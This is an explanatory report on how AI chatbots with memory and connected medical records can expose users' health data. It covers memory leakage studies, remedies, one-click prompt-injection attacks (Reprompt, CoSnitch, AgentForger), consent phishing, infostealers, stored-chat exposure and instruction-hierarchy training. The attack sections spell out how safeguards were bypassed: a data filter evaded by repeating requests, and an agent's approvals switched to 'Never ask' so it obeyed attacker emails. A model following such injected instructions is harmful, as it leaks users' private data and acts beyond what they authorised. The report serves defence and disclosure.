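Keeping all health facts in a separate health space would also cause harm. A penicillin allergy matters when someone packs medicine for a trip, and a knee injury matters when someone asks for an exercise plan. People may not think of these as health questions, so they won't necessarily open the health space or mention the fact again.

Seven of the 12 people in the study by Taheri and colleagues welcomed memory because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability. One, who is blind, didn't want to "keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see". Having to repeat information can stop people who type slowly or tire easily from using the chatbot at all. The study is too small to show how common these views are, but they explain why turning memory off is harder on some people than others.

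The same people described facts turning up where they didn't belong. One had told a chatbot that caregivers helped in the morning, and every later reminder to drink water included advice to have them loosen the bottle cap. Another did research for clients, and the chatbot began to treat a client's details as the user's own. A mix-up like that with medical facts could produce wrong advice. OpenAI says the health connector is for the user's own records, and tells people to use a separate account or project for anyone else's.

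Two participants judged a remembered fact by whether it was relevant to the current request. One of them also wanted the chatbot to show the fact's source and the reason for mentioning it. Marking each message as "remember" or "don't remember" was less popular, and four of the eight participants who discussed such a control rejected it. One pointed out that nobody can specify in advance when a fact will be relevant.

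Five participants also said a chatbot had ignored a physical limit they had already described. One, who has muscular dystrophy, mentioned feeling unwell, and the chatbot suggested taking a walk.

It makes sense to let a chatbot use health facts fairly freely in answers that only the user reads, and to be much stricter with anything meant for someone else. An unnecessary reminder about a bottle cap annoys the user, who can ignore it, but nobody can take back a diagnosis once an employer has read it in a letter.

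### Remedies and what they cost

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried the mildest remedy, sorting the memories under headings such as "health" and "employment" instead of giving the model one long list. They tested seven models on *PersistBench* (2026), where a leak is a memory from one part of life inappropriately affecting an answer about another. These leaks are often less serious than those in CIMemories because the answer may go only to the user.

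The table compares this with other remedies. The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy | Effect on leaks | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sort memories by topic (Hannoon and colleagues) | Down 8.8 points on average, from 56.2% | Failures to use a helpful memory fell from 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Supply only memories similar to the request (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% to 24.4% | Those failures rose from 23.3% to 71.3% |
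| Privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol (Huang and colleagues) | Traits guessed: 40.8% to 25.2% | Replies meeting all needs: 95.1% to 94.8% |
| Mask personal details, one memory system (Yang and colleagues) | 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed: 20.2% to 5.2% |
| Supply no history instead of all of it (Yang and colleagues) | 22.9% to 0% | Full or partial refusals: 3.9% to 53.1% |

Sorting memories under headings takes almost no extra work and is worth doing, but most of the leaks remain because the model still has every memory in its context and some facts fit under several headings. Supplying only the memories similar to the user's request removes more than half of the leaks, but the model then misses most of the helpful memories, such as a penicillin allergy when the user asks for a packing list.

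Privacy instructions gave mixed results. With GPT-5 in CIMemories, stricter wording reduced leaks but also left out more of the facts that the messages needed. The late-2026 models in InferPriv lost almost no usefulness when given privacy instructions. In MemJoin, an instruction roughly halved disclosure with one memory system and made no clear difference with another. Such an instruction is easy to add when requesting a letter, but it won't reliably prevent a reader from guessing the health facts.

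The controls in consumer products work by keeping facts out of the context altogether, which also prevents the model from hinting at them. No published test appears to measure how much they reduce leaks in practice, so the case for them rests on how they work:

- Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from carrying the dose over as a memory, but doesn't disconnect the medical records. A user who wants to keep those out of a letter also has to set Health to "Always ask" and refuse. The cost is repetition.
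- A default temporary chat, which can't read the connected records, suits a single letter, but the user has to remember to open one and supply every relevant fact.
- Project-only memory doesn't keep connected records out of other chats, so it works best with uploaded files and no connector. The chatbot won't know about an allergy elsewhere unless the user repeats it.

With one-way separation, as in ChatGPT's health space of January 2026, the chatbot could consider a user's night shifts when discussing blood pressure, but it couldn't see the blood pressure when writing the letter to the employer. This suits the example, but it also prevents the chatbot from using the allergy when writing the packing list. The separation fails if the user raises health matters in general chats or writes the letter inside the health space.

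A user can reduce that loss by giving the general chatbot a few short facts, such as "allergic to penicillin" or "no heavy lifting", without the records behind them. Six of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed already described their disability to chatbots mainly as a practical need. InferPriv offers some support for this approach. Counting only the reader's first guess, GPT-6.1-Sol with the privacy instruction revealed a trait in 14% of cases when its memory contained only a bare statement of the trait, compared with 21% when it contained detailed records.

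### Filtering by who will read the result

A stricter approach is to choose memories by who is present, before the model sees any of them. Under a rule proposed by Liu, the model receives a memory only if everyone who can see the current conversation was also present when the chatbot recorded that memory. The rule does little against planted falsehoods, but it suits this problem better.

Suppose the user was alone with the chatbot when they discussed the dose, so *A* contains only the user. If the chatbot later replies in an email thread with the employer, *V* contains the user and the employer, and the software leaves out the dose before the model writes anything. If the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public information. Liu's tests found no leaks, which follows from the rule itself. The result confirms that the software applied the rule correctly but is little evidence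 about real conversations.

The rule has a gap in the most common case, when the user drafts the letter alone and sends it later. The user is then the only person in the conversation, so the software supplies the dose. To prevent this, the product would have to ask who will receive the letter and count that person as present from the start. Liu doesn't test this, and the rule doesn't cover the safety of the chatbot's actions.

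It can also withhold facts that everyone in a conversation already knows. If the user has told two colleagues about a nut allergy in separate conversations, neither conversation's audience includes both colleagues. When all three plan a lunch in a group chat, the chatbot can't take the allergy into account. Liu accepts this overblocking and makes no claim about how useful the remaining memories are. For allergies and similar safety facts, a product would need to let the user approve a wider audience.

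Huang and colleagues suggest filtering by what the task needs, which would handle the lone draft better, but they haven't tested it. A person or another model would also have to decide what the task needs, and a model can make the same mistakes as those in CIMemories.

For now, users can do much of this by hand. They can let the chatbot draw on health facts when planning meals or exercise. When writing to an employer, landlord or bank, they can use a default temporary chat and add only the facts the recipient needs. If they wrote the letter in an ordinary chat, they can paste the draft into a temporary one and ask what a reader could guess about the writer's health. This check resembles the InferPriv test and may catch details the user overlooked, such as a mention of a refrigerator for medical supplies.

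## Deceiving the user into opening the way

A user who skims a letter before sending it can accidentally reveal their blood-pressure dose to an employer. An attacker can cause similar harm by persuading the user to take one action, such as pasting a prompt, opening a link or approving a permission request. Defences against prompt injection help less here because the chatbot receives the attacker's instructions as if the user had typed them.

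### Prompts and assistants from strangers

Websites and social media posts offer ready-made prompts for tasks such as making sense of blood tests, and a long one could include an instruction that most readers would skim past. Check Point Research's attack between ChatGPT containers could start with a pasted prompt. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the hidden text was also in the patient's own message.

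A pasted prompt could be more dangerous if it includes a web address. If Rehberger is right that ChatGPT treats addresses in the user's own message as safe, the prompt could supply both the instruction to send out data and an address ChatGPT would allow it to be sent to. No one appears to have tested this publicly. Users can avoid the problem by asking about their lab results in their own words.

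A custom assistant is harder to check than a prompt, because the user sees its name and description but not its instructions. The example closest to a medical case is the "personal doctor" GPT that Check Point Research built to leak a patient's name and assessment.

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) shows how a custom assistant could also steal access to a mailbox. The researchers used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chatbots, to make one that looked like Microsoft's Copilot and had a genuine Microsoft web address. The user pressed "Login", accepted a permission request and copied a code back into the chat. The chatbot then sent the researchers a token, a string of characters that works as a key to the account, which let them read and send the user's email. The token travelled from Microsoft's servers, so the user's web traffic showed no connection to the attacker.

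SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* reported that Microsoft planned to address the method. Datadog Security Labs describes a demonstration and reports no victims, although the headline refers to a "phishing campaign".

### Links that run a prompt

A link can open a chatbot with a question already filled in, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons did. The user can read the question first if the chatbot waits for them to press Enter, but if the chatbot runs the question immediately, clicking the link sends it.

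*Reprompt*, by the security firm Varonis, describes an attack that used such a link against Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's chatbot. The victim clicked once on a genuine Microsoft link, and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but it covered only the first request, so Varonis had Copilot do everything twice. In one test, Copilot left a secret phrase out of the first request but included it in the second.

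The prompt also made Copilot fetch further instructions from the researchers' server, one after another, so nobody could tell from the link what the attacker would take. Copilot disclosed the user's name and location, what it had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. If that conversation had been about a biopsy, the attacker would have learned about it. The theft didn't require a connector, and it continued after the victim closed the tab.

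Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 14 January 2026, when Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported it. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, but in June Varonis published SearchLeak, a similar attack on that product's search feature. The Next Web pointed out that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it, because the link led to microsoft.com.

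A third attack, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), again affected Copilot Personal. A pre-filled prompt normally waited for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link made it run at once. The researchers learned about the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. They used it to take data from a connected Gmail account, and in one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

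Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Copilot Health was in preview for part of that time. Varonis doesn't mention testing Copilot Health, and Microsoft's separation of health chats might have protected them, but that separation didn't cover people who discussed a diagnosis in ordinary Copilot. Varonis found no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

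### AgentForger: a link that built an agent

Workspace agents are shared assistants for organizations that use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they can use connected apps, run on a schedule and ask for approval when needed. A user normally creates one by describing it in a chat, choosing its permissions and testing it. Zenity Labs found that a link could supply the description, and that ChatGPT would start building the agent as soon as the page loaded.

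The victim had to be signed in, have access to workspace agents and have already connected at least one account, such as Outlook. ChatGPT showed no new consent screen because the victim had authorized that account earlier.

After one click, ChatGPT created the agent, attached the victim's connected apps and changed the Outlook setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It also published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. A preview mode intended for testing ran the agent on the victim's real accounts. From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox for emails from the researchers, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results.

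Zenity Labs then gave the agent tasks to see how much damage it could do. The agent found a confidential merger document and a list of all employees with their pay, and collected passwords from Slack messages. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name with a link to a fake Microsoft login page. In another test, the researchers had it prepare a request to approve a $242,500 payment. Zenity Labs considers the combination of sources more dangerous than any single connector, since the agent can use emails to decide which files matter.

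Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, OpenAI fixed it on 8 June and the researchers published it in July. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, OpenAI removed the setting that let a link supply the prompt, and nobody had detected any abuse. The fix came about six weeks before OpenAI opened its health connector to all adult users in the United States. The tests didn't involve medical records, but a hospital employee's mailbox could still have exposed patients' data.

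A prompt could also turn off the agent's approval requests, which Zenity Labs identified as a second cause. Neither account mentions whether OpenAI changed this too. If it didn't, a user who pasted a stranger's prompt into the builder might get the same result without a malicious link.

| Attack | Product | Victim's action | Data the researchers reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | One click | Name, location, facts about the user, summary of the last chat | By 14 January 2026 |
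| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot's search | One click | Email, calendar and stored files | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | One click | Connected Gmail, including a password | 18 August 2026 |
| AgentForger | ChatGPT workspace agents | One click | Email, files, Slack messages; sent messages as the victim | 8 June 2026 |

The link can come from the chatbot itself instead of an email. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May 2026 the firm Permiso Security found that when ChatGPT summarized a web page, it displayed links from the page as clickable links in its own reply. The advice to click only trusted links is difficult to follow when the link appears in a chatbot's answer.

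### Deceptive requests to connect an account

When a user connects a mailbox to a chatbot, the mail provider shows the permissions the chatbot requests. If the user presses "Allow", the provider gives the chatbot a token that grants access to the mailbox without the password. This system is called OAuth. In consent phishing, the app requesting permission belongs to a criminal.

Criminals have used consent phishing since late 2025, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026). They posed as officials, journalists or event planners and sent links to prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. Victims signed in on the provider's genuine page, so there was no fake login page to spot, and multi-factor authentication didn't stop the attack. Changing the password doesn't remove the criminal's access. The victim has to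 revoke the malicious app's permission in the account's security settings.

The FBI's warning concerns email and file accounts and doesn't mention chatbots. VPNCentral's *OAuth Consent Attacks in Entra ID* describes an employee who gave ChatGPT permission to read their email in December 2025, but that request was genuine. Judging by how these permissions work, a fake health assistant could ask for the same permission, or ask the user to share records from a patient portal, though no such case appears to be public.

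Some attacks don't show a permission screen. *ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes a real campaign in which attackers persuaded people to copy a web address from their browser and paste it into the attackers' page. If someone was already signed in, this was enough to give the attackers access to their Microsoft account. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes a service, first seen in April 2026, that lets less skilled criminals steal Microsoft 365 tokens.

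A safe app can also become dangerous after the user approves it. In the 2025 Salesloft-Drift incident, attackers compromised a connector and used its tokens to reach more than 700 organizations' Salesforce accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). Each organization had approved the connector legitimately, so reading the consent screen more carefully wouldn't have helped.

### Stolen chatbot logins

After a user signs in to a chatbot, the website stores a token in the browser so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every page. Infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and tokens from a computer, can steal this token. Thieves can then use it to continue the user's session without a password or a second proof of identity (The Hacker News, *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA*, 2026).

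Such thefts have already affected Claude users. In late August 2026, Anthropic began locking people out of accounts whose sessions infostealers had compromised (Zorz, *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, 2026). According to Anthropic's warning, the thieves wanted to use the chatbot at the victims' expense (Arntz, *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, 2026).

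Newer infostealers look specifically for chatbot sessions. InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) describes one called Aoki, discovered in October, that sorts data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot into a separate folder. The article also cites the security firm SpyCloud's count of more than 130,000 infections with another program, WardenStealer, since August. The count doesn't show how many chatbot accounts the thieves opened.

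IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins were for sale during 2025, but none of the logins that sellers had posted still worked. They came from infections and leaks in 2024 or earlier. The figure shows that criminals collect chatbot logins, but it doesn't show that they could enter 300,000 accounts.

None of these reports describes a thief reading someone's medical records through a chatbot, but a thief with a working ChatGPT session could probably read them as easily as a relative with an unlocked phone. Setting Health to "Always ask" wouldn't prevent this, because the thief would answer the question.

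### What a thief could do with records and chats

Medical records and conversation history are more useful to a criminal together than separately. The records contain diagnoses, clinic names and appointment dates, while the chats can reveal what the user is worried about and who else knows. For example, if a user asks how to tell their partner about a positive test, the chat gives an extortionist most of what they need, which is the secret and the person it is being kept from.

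A fraudster could also use the same material to make a demand for an unpaid bill more convincing, by naming the right clinic and last Tuesday's scan. The chats may contain relatives' names and hundreds of messages in the user's own words, which a language model could imitate to ask one of those relatives for money.

Criminals have done parts of this without a chatbot. In 2020, an extortionist used stolen therapy notes to demand money from patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. For chatbots, the evidence comes mainly from demonstrations, such as the chat summary in Reprompt and the messages that the AgentForger agent sent as the victim. Ryan Anschutz, who leads an incident response team at IBM, warned in IT Brew's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* (2026) that an intruder could stay in a chatbot account and watch what a company was developing, though this is not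 a recorded case.

No public extortion case so far has involved both connected medical records and chats. This may be partly because selling stolen chatbot usage is easier than blackmailing people one by one. Victims also have good reason to stay silent, so the lack of public cases isn't very reassuring.

### Defences that work after the user is fooled

Chatbot makers can stop one-click attacks by waiting for the user to press Enter before running any prompt from a link. In CoSnitch, one forgotten setting was enough to run the prompt automatically, so makers have to check every setting a link can contain. Some people will still press Enter without reading, so Varonis also recommends keeping safeguards active for repeated and follow-up requests. After AgentForger, it also makes sense to let users change approval settings only by hand, never through a prompt.

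Organizations can limit which permissions employees may grant to apps. In July 2025, Microsoft changed its default so that employees need an administrator's consent before they give an app access to SharePoint and OneDrive files. Datadog Security Labs reported that an update due in late October would close most of the remaining gaps, including email and calendars, but not OneNote. The restriction works even if the employee believes the criminal. It doesn't apply to certain administrators, who are especially valuable targets, and it gives administrators more requests to review.

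People with personal accounts have to decide for themselves whether to grant the permissions on the consent screen. An assistant that explains lab results doesn't need permission to send email, so a request for that permission is a good reason to stop. But people approve permission requests out of habit, which limits how much a clearer screen can help.

Regularly reviewing third-party apps and assistants also helps, because removing unused connectors leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to reach. The Hacker News recommends that organizations keep a continuously updated list of the apps that hold tokens. A review would probably not have identified the Salesloft-Drift connector as dangerous, and no published test appears to measure how many attacks such reviews prevent. For health questions, the ordinary chatbot is safer than a stranger's custom version, and the user loses little by choosing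 it.

Phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a passkey, works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. It would have protected colleagues who followed the forged agent's link to the fake Microsoft page. If the account no longer accepts passwords, a stolen password is also useless. But Push Security (2025) found that ConsentFix bypasses passkeys, and passkeys don't stop consent phishing or a thief who already has a session token. Someone whose computer is infected with an infostealer should remove it and then sign out of the chatbot on every device, because changing the password alone may leave the thief's session open.

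Training users has a modest effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees. A link to a real chatbot's website is probably harder to recognize as malicious than the ordinary phishing emails the study tested. Training may still be worthwhile if it teaches a specific habit, such as opening the chatbot directly and typing the question instead of following a link that fills it in.

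## Limiting what stored conversations can expose

A user who never follows a malicious link still has months or years of chats on a company's servers. Since 2023, software bugs, search engines, open databases and court orders have exposed chats without anyone deceiving the user or the model.

### Why a transcript can reveal more than the record

A hospital record may show a positive test, but a chat about the result can also reveal what the patient suspects and plans to do.

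*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such chats with search queries, which usually contain only a few keywords. It also points out that most chatbots title each conversation with a summary of the user's question. The list of titles beside the chat can therefore reveal a diagnosis even if nobody opens a conversation.

Transcripts can also mislead readers about a user's health. Someone might ask about the early signs of Parkinson's disease because of their own tremor, a parent's symptoms or a character in a novel, and a stranger who reads the chat years later may not know which.

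### What disconnecting a source removes

Disconnecting a hospital doesn't remove results already quoted in chats, as OpenAI and Microsoft say in their help articles. The rule for deleted chats comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

| Data | How long the company keeps it | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records synced to ChatGPT | Up to 30 days after the user disconnects the source | Early November 2026 |
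| ChatGPT conversations, including quoted results | Until the user deletes them | Early November 2026 |
| ChatGPT conversations the user has deleted | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or security reasons | June 2025 |
| Records connected to Copilot Health | Not stored in Copilot Health | June 2026 |
| Copilot Health conversations | 18 months by default, unless the user deletes them sooner | June 2026 |

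Likewise, when a parent turns Health off for a teenager's linked account, ChatGPT deletes the synced data but keeps the existing chats.

Clearing the cholesterol results out of ChatGPT therefore takes several steps. The Health tab lists past health chats, and it makes sense to go through them before disconnecting anything, in case the list disappears with the connection. Memories need deleting separately, as do any chats from the January version, which are in the Health Project. Microsoft's "Delete my health data" button removes the conversations, the Health Profile and the connections together.

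How much a breach exposes depends on how many chats the company holds that day. Someone who has two health chats a week builds up about 156 in 18 months and 520 in five years. If the same person deletes each chat on the day it ends, OpenAI should hold about nine at any time, all scheduled for permanent deletion.

### Bugs and accidental publication

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. OpenAI traced this to a bug in open-source software it used to fetch stored data. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the response could go to another user. Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new chat. The bug could have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

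OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added checks that the data belonged to the person requesting it. ChatGPT was not connected to hospital records in 2023, but a chat title like "Coping with an HIV diagnosis" is revealing by itself. Users could limit their exposure to the bug only by storing fewer chats.

Other chats became public because people shared them. A shared link turns a chat into a web page that anyone with the address can open. In mid-2025, ChatGPT also offered a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable, and some people ticked it without realizing that strangers could then find the chat through Google. That July, Fast Company found about 4,500 of these chats. OpenAI soon removed the checkbox and worked with search engines to take the pages down.

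In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Some contained medical questions. Users hadn't opted in to indexing, because pressing "share" was enough to publish a page that search engines could index. If a relative needs one answer from a chat, pasting that answer into a message is safer than sharing a link to the whole conversation.

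### Open databases

Some companies have left stored chats where anyone who found the address could read them. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It held more than a million log entries, some with chat text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

A larger case followed in October 2026. The AI platform 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*. More than 144,000 of them were chat logs, under 1% of the total, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Researchers at Cybernews found the files. Nobody has confirmed that criminals took them, but it can be hard to tell afterwards who copied exposed files.

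### Extensions and trackers

A browser extension with permission to read web pages can read a chat even if the connection is encrypted, because the browser has already decrypted the page. Bekos and colleagues cite a report of malicious extensions that copied conversations from 10 AI platforms. In December 2025, the security firm Koi reported that a free VPN extension and several related ones, with about 8 million users in total, collected people's chats. The code that did this arrived in an automatic update, so checking the extension before installing it wouldn't have helped. Using a separate browser profile with no extensions for health questions is a simple precaution.

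Chatbot websites also contain tracking scripts from advertising and analytics companies. These scripts can read the page title, which on a chatbot's website may be a summary of the conversation. Bekos and colleagues tested the websites of 42 chatbots in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

ChatGPT was among the 21, but Claude, Copilot and Gemini were not. ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google, so neither company received both. OpenAI had removed these trackers by the time of a follow-up test. Of the seven health chatbots in the study, only the companion mode of iAsk leaked conversations. It sent Google the title, the full prompt and the user's email address.

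Claude appears in a separate audit of trackers. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner reviewed the audit's evidence and objected to the claim that ChatGPT and Claude were leaking conversations, because they had passed on titles, web addresses and identifiers but not the chats themselves. The correction is fair, but the title of a health conversation can be its most sensitive part.

Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their results don't show whether refusing would have helped. They also didn't test phone apps.

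### Breaches at suppliers

Many smaller chatbots and health apps send each prompt to another company instead of running their own models, and that company may pass the prompt on again. To find out what happens along the way, the security firm Dragos planted unique fake secrets, such as login keys that opened only empty accounts, in about two million prompts. If anyone tried to use one, Dragos knew that someone had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the test exposed breaches at three companies that host AI models.

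KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes test prompts that Dragos sent between July and November 2026. At one of the three companies, attackers stole every test request sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the company had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. At the other two, some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that the company doesn't store them.

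A flag like this can't stop someone who copies a prompt on its way in. It also works only if every company along the route obeys it. Dragos sent a Chinese AI lab's models test requests that contained secret links and carried a flag against storage or data collection. The lab opened the links from about two-thirds of them. In one case, someone opened a link 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

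Dragos hasn't named the companies, which makes the findings hard to check, and the test provides no specific evidence about ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many suppliers, removed three of them, withdrew 125 endpoints from its Zero Data Retention list and notified customers who might have been affected. It is unclear whether these were the same three companies. Anyone choosing a health app should ask its maker which other companies receive the prompts, because the maker's own promise may not cover them.

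### Court access to chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would delete the evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June, calling the publishers' suspicion a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

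The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models without a Zero Data Retention agreement. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege'* explained that the order applied to temporary chats as well as deleted ones. That June, someone who deleted a chat about a miscarriage would have seen it disappear from their account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy of the replies.

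OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement with the publishers. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving output from certain accounts. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was storing the data from April to September separately, where only a small legal and security team could access it.

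The publishers also wanted to read chats. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute then narrowed to a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024 (dates from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025), which excluded business and education customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample for relevant conversations instead of handing it all over, but Magistrate Judge Wang rejected the proposal. District Judge Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, and OpenAI complied, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

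OpenAI first ran the chats through a process meant to remove or mask personal details, and it restricted copying and printing. Wang considered these measures, together with a protective order, enough to protect users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The process is weakest on ordinary text, where removing a name doesn't disguise a description such as "the only cellist at her school with cystic fibrosis". But the readers are lawyers and experts under court supervision, so the risk to her family is much lower than it would be with an open database.

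In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

By October, OpenAI was arguing that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies of articles in the 20 million chats, or about one in 833,000 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The low rate helps OpenAI's defence, but it also suggests how many unrelated conversations a court may order a company to hand over. In early November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

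OpenAI released ChatGPT's health connector in January 2026, so neither the 20 million chats nor the data preserved in 2025 can include records synced through it. They may include lab results that people pasted in. A later lawsuit could cover newer chats, and other AI companies could also be targets. Anthropic agreed to produce five million conversations in another case.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) warns that others may also get access to chats through legal proceedings or workplace tools. In an injury claim, for example, the other side might ask for everything the claimant told a chatbot about an old back problem. Someone who expects a lawsuit should get legal advice before deleting relevant chats, because courts can penalize people for destroying evidence.

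### Matching the remedy to the exposure

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting chats | Later breaches, history bugs, stolen logins and most later court demands | Copies that others already have; chats under a legal hold |
| Temporary chats | The same, without having to remember to delete | Extensions, trackers and theft during the chat; an order like the one in 2025 |
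| Shorter automatic retention | Exposure of old chats | Theft of recent chats, or of prompts as they arrive |
| Revoking a shared link | New visitors to the page | Copies in archives or on other people's devices |
| Encryption at rest | Theft of a disk or backup without the key | Leaks through the running service |
| Sealed hardware | Snooping by the provider's staff or an intruder on its servers | Prompt injection, extensions and stolen logins |
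| Processing on the device | Breaches and court demands at the chatbot company | Theft or infection of the device |

For most people, deleting old health chats is the most useful of these measures, because it protects against several causes of exposure at once and needs no new technology. It also removes explanations that someone with a long illness may want to compare from year to year, but a user can save the useful ones in a file at home before deleting the chats. Temporary chats suit one-off questions better, although the default kind can't read connected records.

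With encryption at rest, a company scrambles the data on its disks and keeps the key elsewhere, so a thief who takes a disk without the key can't read the data. OpenAI encrypts all chats this way and adds further encryption for connected health data. Microsoft also encrypts Copilot Health data.

Encrypting stored records doesn't protect them once the chatbot has to read them to answer a question. When the user asks about cholesterol, the company's software fetches the encrypted result, decrypts it and puts the number 120 into the context as plain text. If a hidden instruction then gets the model to send the number to a stranger, the stranger can read it. The software also decrypts chats for a thief with a stolen login, and it did the same for the people who saw other users' chat titles in March 2023. An open storage folder can have this problem too, since the storage service may decrypt the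 files for anyone it lets in.

Sealed hardware limits what a server's operators can see. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the operators can't look into. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. Apple has used such a system since 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and says it keeps none of the data after replying.

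If the company never holds a readable copy of the conversations, it can't lose one in a breach or hand one to a court. The user still has to trust the hardware, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections. Malicious instructions in a letter can still deceive the model, and data can still leave through any outside connection it has. Keeping a chat history under this arrangement requires a key that only the user holds, and a user who loses the key loses the history.

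Running the model on a phone or laptop means no chatbot company receives the conversations, provided the app doesn't search the web or back up its chats online. The models that fit on such devices are weaker than those behind ChatGPT or Claude. They may be good enough to explain a standard blood test, but a complicated medical history is harder.

People who run their own model can also expose it by accident. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints open to the internet, and only 2% had a basic login check. The count doesn't show how many held anything private. A home user can avoid the problem by allowing connections only from the computer that runs the model, though the model then won't be available from a phone.

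## How far model training, filters and approval prompts reduce attacks

Deleting old chats leaves less for an attacker to steal, but it doesn't protect against hidden instructions in a new appointment letter, which the chatbot has to read to be useful. To make such an attack less likely to work, companies try to train the model to give a letter less authority than the user, run classifiers that look for hostile text or suspicious actions, and ask the user to approve sensitive steps.

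### Training the model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that a model should rank instructions by source. The operator's rules rank highest, the user's request comes next, and text from tools, such as a web page or an email, ranks lowest. Training on examples of conflicting instructions teaches the model to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there.

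A rule that ranks instructions by source is hard to apply to a hospital letter, which might tell the patient to fast for 12 hours and bring a list of medicines. If the user says "help me get ready for this appointment", the model should write the list. If the letter also contains an instruction to send last year's results to an unfamiliar address, the model should refuse. Both instructions come from the same low-ranked source, so the model also has to judge which of them serves what the user wanted.

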